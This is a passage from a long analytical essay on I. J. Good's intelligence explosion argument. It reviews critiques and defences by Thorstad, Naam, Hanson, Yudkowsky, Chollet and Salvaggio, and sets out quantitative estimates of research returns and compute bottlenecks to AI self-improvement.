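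That is a demanding standard, because Good didn't say that anything would happen overnight. If a factory takes three years to build, the design step takes longer, but the resulting machine is just as much of an improvement. Slow construction is therefore a reason to doubt step (e), that the design steps come quickly, but not step (d), that the gains add up to something very large. A component that nobody can improve at all is a reason to doubt both.

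Thorstad also expects progress to run into physical limits, as Moore's law has. Packing more transistors into the same area requires more energy and creates more heat, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Thorstad allows that people may find ways around these limits, since they apply to one technology, but he expects growth to slow while people look. Physical limits matter less the further the first ultraintelligent machine is from them, and Hutter thinks that computers have a very long way to go.

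### What more computing power has bought

Thorstad's next reason is that intelligence has grown much more slowly than the hardware behind it. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reserves. In each field, computing power rose exponentially while performance rose only linearly. He also notes that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

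The calculation in the Princeton CITP post assumes that a self-improving machine gets returns like those in chess, so that its rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence after a time T would then grow like T log T. A machine with an intelligence of one million would improve only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of one thousand.

For chess and Go, though, part of the contrast comes from the logarithmic Elo scale. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure of performance that rises exponentially. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, offers a candidate. It measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and found that the length of task AI systems could complete with about a 50% success rate had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. But developers were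 also increasing computing power exponentially over those years, so this trend doesn't show that returns were rising.

Good never claimed that intelligence is proportional to hardware, and his remark about whales, which may have three times as many neurons as people, suggests he thought it was not. Thorstad's evidence is about how much a machine gains from more computing power, whereas the returns premise is about how much it gains from a cleverer designer. The evidence counts against Good only to the extent that clever designers have to rely on more computing power.

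### Who has to prove what

Thorstad also argues that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Very fast growth usually doesn't last. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which continued growth would make the world's population infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Someone who extends a steep curve over many orders of magnitude therefore needs reasons to think it will stay steep.

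This counts against Chalmers's example of Turing. Thorstad points out that the example comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Even if returns were high then, they could still fall after many design steps.

But how extraordinary the claim is depends on what "explosion" means. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would rise a thousandfold in twenty, and he says that exponential growth is often too slow to produce the behaviour people expect of an explosion. Good might well have been satisfied with a thousandfold rise in that time. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a defence of the hypothesis against recent philosophical critics, defines an intelligence explosion as a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. The claim that such a period will occur is much weaker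 and so needs less support.

### Naam's estimate of the feedback loop

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) he estimates that this feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects very rapid progress, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

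One way to read Naam's estimate is to define the strength of the loop as the percentage of further improvement that each 1% improvement produces. A loop with a strength of 1 sustains itself, so the estimate puts the present strength between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, a 1% improvement from outside the loop, through new computers or more staff, leads to a further 0.2%, then 0.04% and so on, for a total of 1.25%. The loop makes progress a quarter faster, but progress still depends on those outside inputs.

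Part of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI. He reports that the company increased its use of tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) to 124 times as many per researcher, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. On those figures, each doubling of token use added about 7% to the number of experiments. However, the number of experiments also depends on how many computers are available, and it doesn't measure whether the experiments were better chosen. He also found that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than would be expected from their scores on coding tests.

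Three weeks later, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) considered whether large numbers of agents could make up for weak feedback. He concluded that adding AI agents in parallel mostly solves problems faster. It helps much less with harder problems, where the gains diminish quickly and may stop altogether. If he is right, the reply that researchers can multiply is much weaker, because a million copies of a machine may get stuck at the same place as one. Noah Smith, the economics writer whose blog carried both articles, mentions a possible counterexample in his introduction. Many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A swarm can evidently solve a very hard problem, but we can't tell from this result how much a smaller one would have achieved.

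Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, contrasts Naam's case with that of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI now excels, because people can check the results, which lets machines practise over thousands of rounds, and because there are many easy gains for anyone persistent enough to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. He expects AI systems to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

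Patel's argument challenges the claim that the difficulty lies in the problem and not in the researcher. Which discoveries are easy depends on who is looking, and a tireless machine that has read everything may find many that people missed, though it could exhaust these too. Patel gives a reason to expect rapid progress up to the level of the best experts, but Good's explosion begins with machines far above that level. Naam's estimate, on the opposing side, has a similar limitation because it describes the AI systems of 2026, and the strength of the loop could change a great deal before anyone builds an ultraintelligent machine.

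### Improvement that converges

In 2012, McDermott objected to Chalmers that a series of improving machines can converge on a limit. This objection holds for any research field. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) that machines need not improve without limit, only enough to vastly surpass humans.

Both points are correct, and which matters more depends on how fast the gains shrink. Suppose again that the best human scores 100, the first machine scores 200 and its successor gains 50 points. The table shows what happens if each later gain is a fixed fraction of the one before.

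| Each gain as a fraction of the last | Limit of the series | Design steps to get halfway from 200 to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 700 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 5,200 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 50,200 | 693 |

All four series converge and begin with the same gain, but the limit is three times the best human's score in the top row and 502 times in the bottom row. McDermott's point therefore refutes Good's "unquestionably" but gives no reason to expect a low limit. Muehlhauser and Salamon's reply needs evidence that the limit is high, and in this example a higher limit takes more design steps to approach.

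### Alexander's theorem

The logician Samuel Alexander tried to prove that one kind of chain has to end, whatever the returns to intelligence. In *Measuring the Intelligence of an Idealized Mechanical Knowing Agent* (2019), he considers machines that have unlimited time and know only true statements. He measures their intelligence with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. The first ordinal after all the finite numbers is ω (omega), followed by ω + 1, and so on. Computer programs can describe some of these ordinals, and a machine's intelligence is roughly how high an ordinal it can describe with programs it knows to be correct.

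Suppose machine A designs machine B, and A knows B's code and knows that B is truthful. A can use the code to list every description of an ordinal that B will ever recognise as correct. Since A knows that B is truthful, it knows that these descriptions are correct, and it can combine them into a description of a still higher ordinal. A is therefore more intelligent than B on this measure. In a chain where every machine knows its successor's code and knows that its successor is truthful, intelligence falls at each design step.

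A strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals must end. A sequence that starts at ω, for example, must next drop to a finite number, and only finitely many drops are possible from there.

Alexander's result that no such chain can continue forever holds even if ordinals are a poor measure of intelligence. The proof uses the measure, but the result is not stated in terms of intelligence. The further claim that each machine is less intelligent than its designer depends on the measure. Good would have had reason to reject that claim, because the measure ignores speed, skill at experiments and most other intellectual activities. A successor could score slightly lower on the measure while being far better at physics, engineering and machine design.

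The theorem does not limit the length of the chain either. The first step down from ω can be to a million or a trillion, leaving room for that many further steps, and an explosion might need only a few dozen. The theorem also sets a very strict condition, that the designer must know its successor will never accept a falsehood. Good expected designers to find the right network partly by experiment and then to teach it like a child. They might have excellent evidence that such a machine was reliable without knowing that it was infallible, in which case the theorem would not apply.

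### A floor under one task

Mathematicians can sometimes prove exactly how far a task leaves room for improvement. The Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its frequencies, is an example. Calculating it directly for n measurements takes about n² operations. In 1965, the year of Good's paper, James Cooley and John Tukey published a method that takes about n log n, with the logarithm to base 2. (They cited a related method that Good had published in 1958.)

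In November 2026, OpenAI settled the question for the standard linear-circuit model, in which each operation adds fixed multiples of two earlier numbers. It proved that about n times the square root of log n operations are enough and that no method in this model can do with fewer, as Andreas Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026). The proof has passed the proof checker Lean. The multiples can be of any size in this model. If their size is limited, a theorem that Jacques Morgenstern published in 1973 still requires on the order of n log n operations. For n = 2²⁰, or about a million measurements, and ignoring constant factors, the numbers are:

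| Method | Operations | Improvement on the method above |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | 1.1 trillion | |
| Cooley and Tukey, 1965 | 21 million | about 52,000 times |
| OpenAI, 2026 (multiples of any size) | 4.7 million | about 4.5 times |

In this model, even a designer a million times more intelligent than any human could reduce only the constant factor. That reduction may matter in practice, but otherwise returns to intelligence on this task have run out for any designer.

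However, machine design is not a single fixed task. A designer who can't speed up the Fourier transform might settle for an approximation, use hardware that works differently, or design a machine that doesn't need the transform at all. Nobody has proved a comparable bound for building intelligent machines.

Without a proof, it is also hard to tell when an algorithm can no longer be improved. Thorstad suggests that computer scientists may already be close to the best possible versions of algorithms they have studied for a very long time. But after studying the Fourier transform for 61 years following Cooley and Tukey's work, they could still improve the algorithm by a factor of about 4.5 for a million measurements, in the linear-circuit model and ignoring constant factors.

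## The view that designing machines is not the work of one mind

Good compared his ultraintelligent machine with individual people ("any man however clever"), but nobody designs a modern computer alone. Thousands of people work on its chips, software and manufacturing equipment, relying on textbooks, test results and factories from earlier generations. A machine that far surpasses each of these people may not surpass all of them together, even if returns to intelligence are high.

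Step (a), the claim that if a machine is a better designer than any human, it can design a machine better than itself, fails because of this gap. Chalmers defends the step on the grounds that humans designed the first such machine. His defence uses "humans" in two senses, since the machine surpasses every individual human but a community of humans designed it.

Suppose thousands of people designed the first machine, which scores 200 for intelligence. Any one of them working alone could have designed a machine that scores 10 at best, while the first machine working alone can design one that scores 50 at best. The first machine then far surpasses every human at designing machines, yet it can't design anything close to its own level. There is no explosion in this case, but Good's stated premises can all be true, at least if "even better machines" means better than any one person could design.

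One repair is to redefine an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses the whole community. Bostrom's "crossover" already compares the machine with everyone else combined. The new definition makes step (a) much easier to defend, but it also makes the machine harder to build. How much harder depends on how much people gain by working together. The machine could read what the community has written and perhaps use its tools, but it would have to replace the community's labour and its members' unwritten knowledge.

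### Hanson's case against a lone project

The economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University argued about this with Yudkowsky in 2008, on a blog they shared, and again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local increase in an AI's capability. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a passage in which he explains that "fast" means weeks or hours rather than years or decades. "Local" means that one project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. Good's 1965 passage contains neither claim.

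Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to improve one another, and keep the results secret until it can take over most industries. The closest real example he knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed something similar in 1962 but did not aim to take over anything. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public its first computer mouse, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. The team was using its own tools to build better ones, but it never got far ahead of the rest of the world, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much. Useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

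Hanson thinks AI improves as locomotives did, through many small advances, a pattern economists find in most innovation. He compared intelligence to whatever makes New York a better city than others, which is thousands of little things rather than a single feature that anyone could improve. Ideas also spread between teams, and a team with thirty insights that its rivals lack will be missing as many of theirs, so its overall lead stays small. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* that gives fifteen reasons for doubting a local explosion. One is that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. Another is that the high-level architecture of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance in sixty years of research.

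In *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), Hanson counts only three events in the last few million years that suddenly and lastingly raised the rate of growth: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He attributes all three mainly to better ways of sharing innovations, and says the gains were more widely spread each time.

Yudkowsky replied that in all these cases the thing doing the improving stayed much the same. Engelbart's tools did not change his team's brains, and scientists have built on one another's discoveries for centuries with the same brains the first farmers had. An AI that could redesign itself would improve its ability to make further improvements. He also denied that human minds combine well and, like Solomonoff, blamed the need to put ideas into words. Four chimpanzees have about as much brain between them as one human, but they can't compete with one. He pointed out that a project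 can prevent leaks if it is willing to do what secrecy requires, as the US National Security Agency does.

Hanson explains the chimpanzee example differently, so it doesn't settle the matter. He thinks humans pulled ahead mainly because they could accumulate knowledge through culture, which chimpanzees could not do well enough. That would make the human advantage another case of sharing. Yudkowsky later cited a chess game in which the world's best player, Garry Kasparov, beat thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves online. But a chess team has to agree on one move at a time, so most of its members duplicate one another's work. Engineers can divide a computer into parts and design them separately, so a community probably adds more to machine design than to a game of chess.

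In his summary of the 2011 debate, Hanson said the key issue was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. If a few such insights remain, each might help its discoverer find the next before anyone else. Large language models have since given some support to both men's views. The models owe much of their ability to an enormous quantity of text that other people wrote, as Hanson would expect, but they absorb it through a general method of training, which is closer to what Yudkowsky called the "core trick called learning". The industry has not developed quite as either man described. No single project is far ahead of all the others, but *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) describes two or three companies consolidating as an oligopoly, with access to the best models and the resources to build the next ones.

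Hanson's argument is more about who would benefit from an explosion than about whether one would happen. He said in 2011 that growth could be very quick on a world scale, and that the question was how local it would be. Good did not say that the explosion would happen inside one project. If machines all over the world improved one another's designs and shared the results, Good's conclusion could be true even if Yudkowsky's were false. Hanson's account of history gives some support to this idea, because machines that can copy knowledge directly to one another would share innovations far better than people do.

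### Chollet on brains and civilisation

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the widely used software library Keras, made a broader attack in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky quoted the essay at length and answered it in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published.

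Chollet argues that intelligence works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A clever person who grew up in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". He says that if the brain alone determined what people could achieve, those with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional control over their circumstances and would solve major outstanding problems, but in practice they don't. In his view, most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers and science. He concludes that civilisation as a whole will build the first superhuman AI, and that this AI will be no more able than any individual person to build a better one.

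This is the gap in step (a), since a machine could surpass every person and still fall short of the community. But Chollet concludes that every machine must fall short, which doesn't follow.

Yudkowsky's main counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. People had built up their knowledge of the game over many generations, but the program began with only the rules, played against itself for three days, and became far better than any human. A single system can therefore outdo the accumulated efforts of a civilisation in at least one activity, and Yudkowsky asks why designing AI should be different. One possible answer is that a Go program can finish a practice game very quickly and the result is certain, whereas somebody who designs a learning machine may have to build and train it to find out whether the design works well, as Good expected.

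Yudkowsky responds to the example of clever individuals by arguing that the differences between people are tiny compared with the possible differences between minds. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than normal or 10,000 times faster, so his career is little evidence of what a machine with those advantages could do. Clever people also cannot enlarge, copy or redesign their own brains, so their failure to improve their minds explosively is weak evidence about machines that could do all three.

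Chollet also claims that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster but their computers did not, progress might become 50 times faster. If the computers became 1,000 times faster and the researchers did not, he expects progress to be at most five times faster. These are only guesses, but Yudkowsky concedes part of Chollet's point in making them, since everything that has not sped up would hold progress to a twentieth of the researchers' gain in speed.

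In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues share Chollet's view of intelligence as social. They criticise the dominant vision of AI for treating intelligence as autonomous, and they favour systems that support human cooperation. This is a view about what people should build, and it gives no separate reason to think that autonomous machines could not design their successors.

### Changing society and changing machines

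Chollet expected the rest of society to slow AI's improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a similar-sounding claim about AI's effects. They argue that human and organisational change, more than progress in AI capabilities, will determine how fast AI transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They treat such bottlenecks as a problem to work on, and ask how regulators and researchers could make trials faster.

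The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three predictions that people often treat as one. The first is that AI systems will soon automate most AI research and speed it up. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and the third is that those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. Kapoor and colleagues' claim about organisations bears on the third. Good's explosion is a rise in machine intelligence, so it corresponds to the first two, leaving aside their timing. For example, machines could become vastly more intelligent in a few laboratories while hospitals took decades to change how they work.

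Kapoor and colleagues do not use the bottlenecks they describe as an argument against recursive self-improvement. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan to measure how close AI systems are to doing open-ended research on AI. Slow organisations would hold back the explosion itself only where a design step depends on them. For instance, if the next machine needs a new power station, the wait for planning permission is part of the time it takes to build the machine.

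A second article from November 2026, Eryk Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, does bear on the explosion. Salvaggio (2026) quotes Good's passage and asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. An AI system can improve by practice if an automatic signal, such as a test that marks a program right or wrong, replaces human judgement. Salvaggio argues that current models can't produce equally good signals for every part of their design. Where no such signal exists, people still have to judge the results. The "self" that improves is then a group of people and machines, and it can advance only as fast as the people in it can judge the results.

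Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine answers Salvaggio's objection. Judging research is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would do it far better than any person. The objection is stronger against the idea that systems like those of 2026 could start an explosion by themselves, before anyone has built a machine that meets the definition.

### Replacing the community with copies

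The main reply to all these arguments is that people, or the machine itself, could copy the machine and run the copies fast. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom explains why some individuals greatly influenced history. But he argued that a simulated population of even average humans would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one. If he is right, Chollet's emphasis on civilisation is a reason to build a whole population of machines.

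Copying the machine could repair step (a) without changing Good's definition. Suppose that copies of the first ultraintelligent machine replace all the members of the community that designed it. Each copy is far better than the person it replaces at every intellectual activity, including explaining ideas and criticising other people's. The new community should therefore be able to design a better machine than the old community did. This argument applies Chalmers's reasoning to communities instead of individuals. It assumes that a group with better members is a better group, and that the machines have equipment at least as good as the people had.

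A design that takes 1,000 people five years requires 5,000 person-years of work. A machine that does the work of 10 designers would need 500 years to do it alone. A thousand copies of the machine would need half a year if they could divide the work perfectly. One machine running 1,000 times as fast would also need half a year, without having to divide the work.

Real projects include some waiting. Suppose that half a year of the original five went on manufacturing and tests that extra designers could not have shortened. That leaves 4,500 person-years of work to divide among the copies.

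| Copies | Time if all the work divides | Time if half a year is waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 years | 450½ years |
| 100 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 1,000,000 | 4 hours | 6 months |

A hundred copies of the machine only match the original team. A thousand make the project several times faster, even with the waiting, but going from a thousand to a million hardly cuts the time in half, because copies can shorten only the time each design step spends on thinking.

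The example also assumes that the thousandth copy is as useful as the first. Salvaggio doubts this for current AI agents, which are many instances of the same training. He thinks a self-improving system needs diverse input, and compares one without it to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound becomes noise. If one copy overlooks a design flaw, the others may too. Salvaggio does not think the problem is impossible to solve. Developers could train the copies on different material, but they would have to pay for the extra training. Human communities get some of this variety without trying, because their members have led different lives.

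The number of copies depends on what each one costs, which Hanson modelled long before most of this debate. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* assumes that the number of machine workers can grow as fast as the demand for labour requires. While computers are expensive, machines do only the few jobs at which they have the greatest advantage, and they have little effect on growth. Once machines are cheap enough to do most jobs, Hanson's cautious estimates have the world economy doubling every 18 months instead of every 16 years, even if the machines are no cleverer than people. This version of the model also assumes that the price of computers halves every two years, whatever the machines discover. The result is an economic boom, not yet an intelligence explosion, but it shows how much a large enough population of merely competent machines might do.

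If the first machine used up the £100 million or so that Good thought obtainable, a thousand copies at the same price would cost £100 billion. Without that money there would be only one machine, which in the example needs 500 years. The costs of modern AI are different because a company can train a model once and then run many copies of it. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading American AI company will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them machines. But every copy takes up computers that could be running experiments, so the benefit of adding more depends on how far extra researchers can make up for less computing power for experiments.

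## Measured returns to AI research and the need for computing power

Disagreements about Good's intelligence explosion are often about two quantities. One is r, the number of software doublings for each doubling of research effort. The other is how far extra thinking can make up for a fixed supply of compute. Good gave no figure for either. Economists and forecasters have begun to estimate both, so data can support or undermine his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues quote his sentence and reply that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input slows the feedback.

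Most of this work concerns a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. This is a narrower event than the one Good described. He could be right even if better software alone is not enough to cause an explosion, because machines could also design and build more computers.

### Estimates from past progress

Estimating r requires records of how much software improved and how much effort went into improving it. If both grew steadily, r is the growth rate of software performance divided by the growth rate of effort.

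In 2024, Erdil and colleagues fitted the research equation to five kinds of software. Their best data came from the chess program Stockfish, for which they estimated r at about 0.83, just below the threshold of 1. They had so little data on the other four kinds that those estimates were very uncertain. For linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, the 90% interval ran from 0.25 to 3.1. They also warned that dividing one growth rate by the other, a shortcut used in several later estimates, probably overstates the returns in chess substantially.

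Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, combined those results with evidence on language models. One analysis had found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of given ability had halved every 3.6 months, but part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson used a halving time of six months for both. As a rough check, they looked at algorithms of every kind, which had typically improved by 28% a year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates had grown by about 7% a year. This suggests an r of around 4.

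Their best guess for AI software was an r of 1 to 4. They got this range by raising the measured figures by up to a factor of two for improvements made after a model's main training, such as giving it tools, and by perhaps another factor of two for entirely new abilities. Nobody had measured either adjustment well, so the upper part of the range depends on their judgement.

In late 2025, Ho and Whitfill made new estimates of about 1.9 for language models and about 1.3 for computer vision, using the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. Paper counts are a poor measure of effort, as Ho and Whitfill acknowledge, partly because ideas spread between fields. For instance, language models rely on "residual connections", which owe much to computer vision research that a count of language papers leaves out.

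They therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's own inputs after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Each year, software efficiency roughly tripled, the company's staff grew 2.3-fold and its spending on compute grew 3.7-fold. If only staff count as research effort, these figures give an r of about 1.3, which is above the threshold. If compute also counts, with a weight of two thirds to match its approximate share of the research budget, r falls to about 0.96, just below the threshold.

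Tadepalli gives the most recent estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). He argues that r should be based on the compute needed to run a model, because the size of an automated workforce depends on that amount, whereas most estimates use the compute needed to train one. His main evidence is the decline in the compute models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. He pools this with three training-based estimates and finds that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and laboratory staff 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07.

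| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software in general | | 1–4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
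| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 |

Apart from Eth and Davidson's best guess, the ranges are 90% or 95% intervals. All but one include 1 or start at 1. The exception is an estimate for language models that uses the count of papers, and its range starts just above 1. The estimates share much of their data, so their rough agreement is weaker support than seven independent results would be.

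### What the estimates imply

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) worked out what would follow if Ho and Whitfill's figures were right. They averaged the results for three fields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assumed that the first doubling of software quality would take four and a half months. Each later doubling would then take about 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

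But a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Since some work is duplicated, the pace should at most double. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone. Keeping the ratio but lowering λ to 1 lengthens the 17 months to about 23. The acceleration is slower but still dramatic, so the value of r matters more than λ for this calculation.

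Tadepalli's r matters less by itself because he has a second condition for an explosion. AI must become cheaper to run, and it must also take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. If it took over those tasks too slowly, a few people would hold up a huge automated workforce. A fixed number of machine researchers would be divided among more and more tasks if AI did not become cheaper to run.

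To measure the second condition, Tadepalli used METR's record of the length of tasks that AI can complete. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to better software. He assumed that work in AI research is spread over long and short tasks in the same way as METR's test tasks, in which case each doubling would automate about 60% of the work that still needs people. His central estimate for this condition is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, but the interval runs from 0.6 to 8.2.

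Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible range of each input, and both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 draws. That result is far from the certainty of Good's "unquestionably", though Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion, since it only describes the ranges he put in.

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback was already strong enough in 2026 for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. They put the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling each year. They measured AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and found that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their best figure was a fourfold speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points,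 or 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

On those numbers the loop has a little over half the strength it needs, whereas Naam estimated that it was five to ten times too weak. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to rise, since each new generation of models has helped researchers more than the last. In a pilot study that METR ran in August 2025, experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records of prediction) estimated the chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

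### From human researchers to machines

All the estimates of r come from years when people did nearly all the research and compute was growing very fast. Some software progress may therefore have been a by-product of bigger computers. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. If researchers kept finding easy improvements because each new generation of hardware made new ones possible, r would be lower once hardware stopped growing.

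Economists have also tested the research equation against growth of only a few percent a year, whereas an explosion would multiply the number of researchers many times within a few years. The equation allows an infinite workforce to make infinite progress at once, but Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many first-rate researchers couldn't do that in five minutes. They would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

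Machines may also be good at a different part of the work. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to an apple-picking robot that can pick everything up to a certain height. Its first day would suggest high returns, but once it had stripped the lower branches, adding more robots of the same height would bring in nothing. A taller robot would reach more apples. An r measured from human pickers, who reach different heights and pick more slowly, doesn't describe either robot well.

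The value of r measured for human researchers could also be too low for machines, because the research equation counts a cleverer researcher only as more of the same effort. Tadepalli observes that, if this were right, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If they would not, a cleverer machine contributes something that more copies of the old machine cannot. Good's argument concerns machines that far surpass every human researcher, so it depends more on the size of this contribution than on the exact value of r.

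### How far thought can replace compute

AI developers have to divide a fixed stock of computers between running machine researchers, testing their ideas and training the next model. Running the researchers looks fairly easy. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. That is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, provided that an expert-level model needs no more compute to run than today's models. OpenAI employs only thousands of people. With so many machine researchers, experiments are likely to be the scarce input.

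Economists describe such a case with a production function, a formula for how much output a combination of inputs yields. Let K be the compute available for experiments and L the amount of thinking, each starting at 1. If the two have equal weights, research output is

F = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. At 0 the inputs are useful only in a fixed proportion, like lorries and drivers. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows. Output then approaches a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1−σ)) for the original amount of compute. When σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.)

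| Increase in thinking, with compute fixed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 14 | 1,000 | 250,500 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | no limit | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a million times as much thinking can at most double the pace of research. At 0.8, the limit is a sixteenfold increase. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses ρ = −0.2, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.83. At that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold.

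Intelligence can keep rising even if the pace of research has a ceiling. Suppose that r is 2 and λ is 1, that human researchers would need a year for the first doubling of software effectiveness, and that the elasticity is 0.8. Working alone, the humans would need 75 years for the first ten doublings, because each takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. Machines that raised the pace of research to its sixteenfold limit would need less than five. Progress would slow throughout, so this wouldn't count as an explosion under a definition that requires acceleration, but software would still become about a thousand times as effective within five years.

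Even without a ceiling, an explosion is not guaranteed. At an elasticity of exactly 1, thinking contributes only in proportion to its weight. Ho and Whitfill put the weight of compute at about two thirds, which leaves one third for thinking. On fixed hardware, r would therefore have to exceed 3 for growth to speed up. Weighted by that third, their central estimate of r for language models would fall from 1.9 to about 0.6.

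### Two readings of the laboratories' records

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution, or how easily compute replaces people, from the behaviour of AI companies. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and computing prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to wages. The stronger this response, the higher the elasticity.

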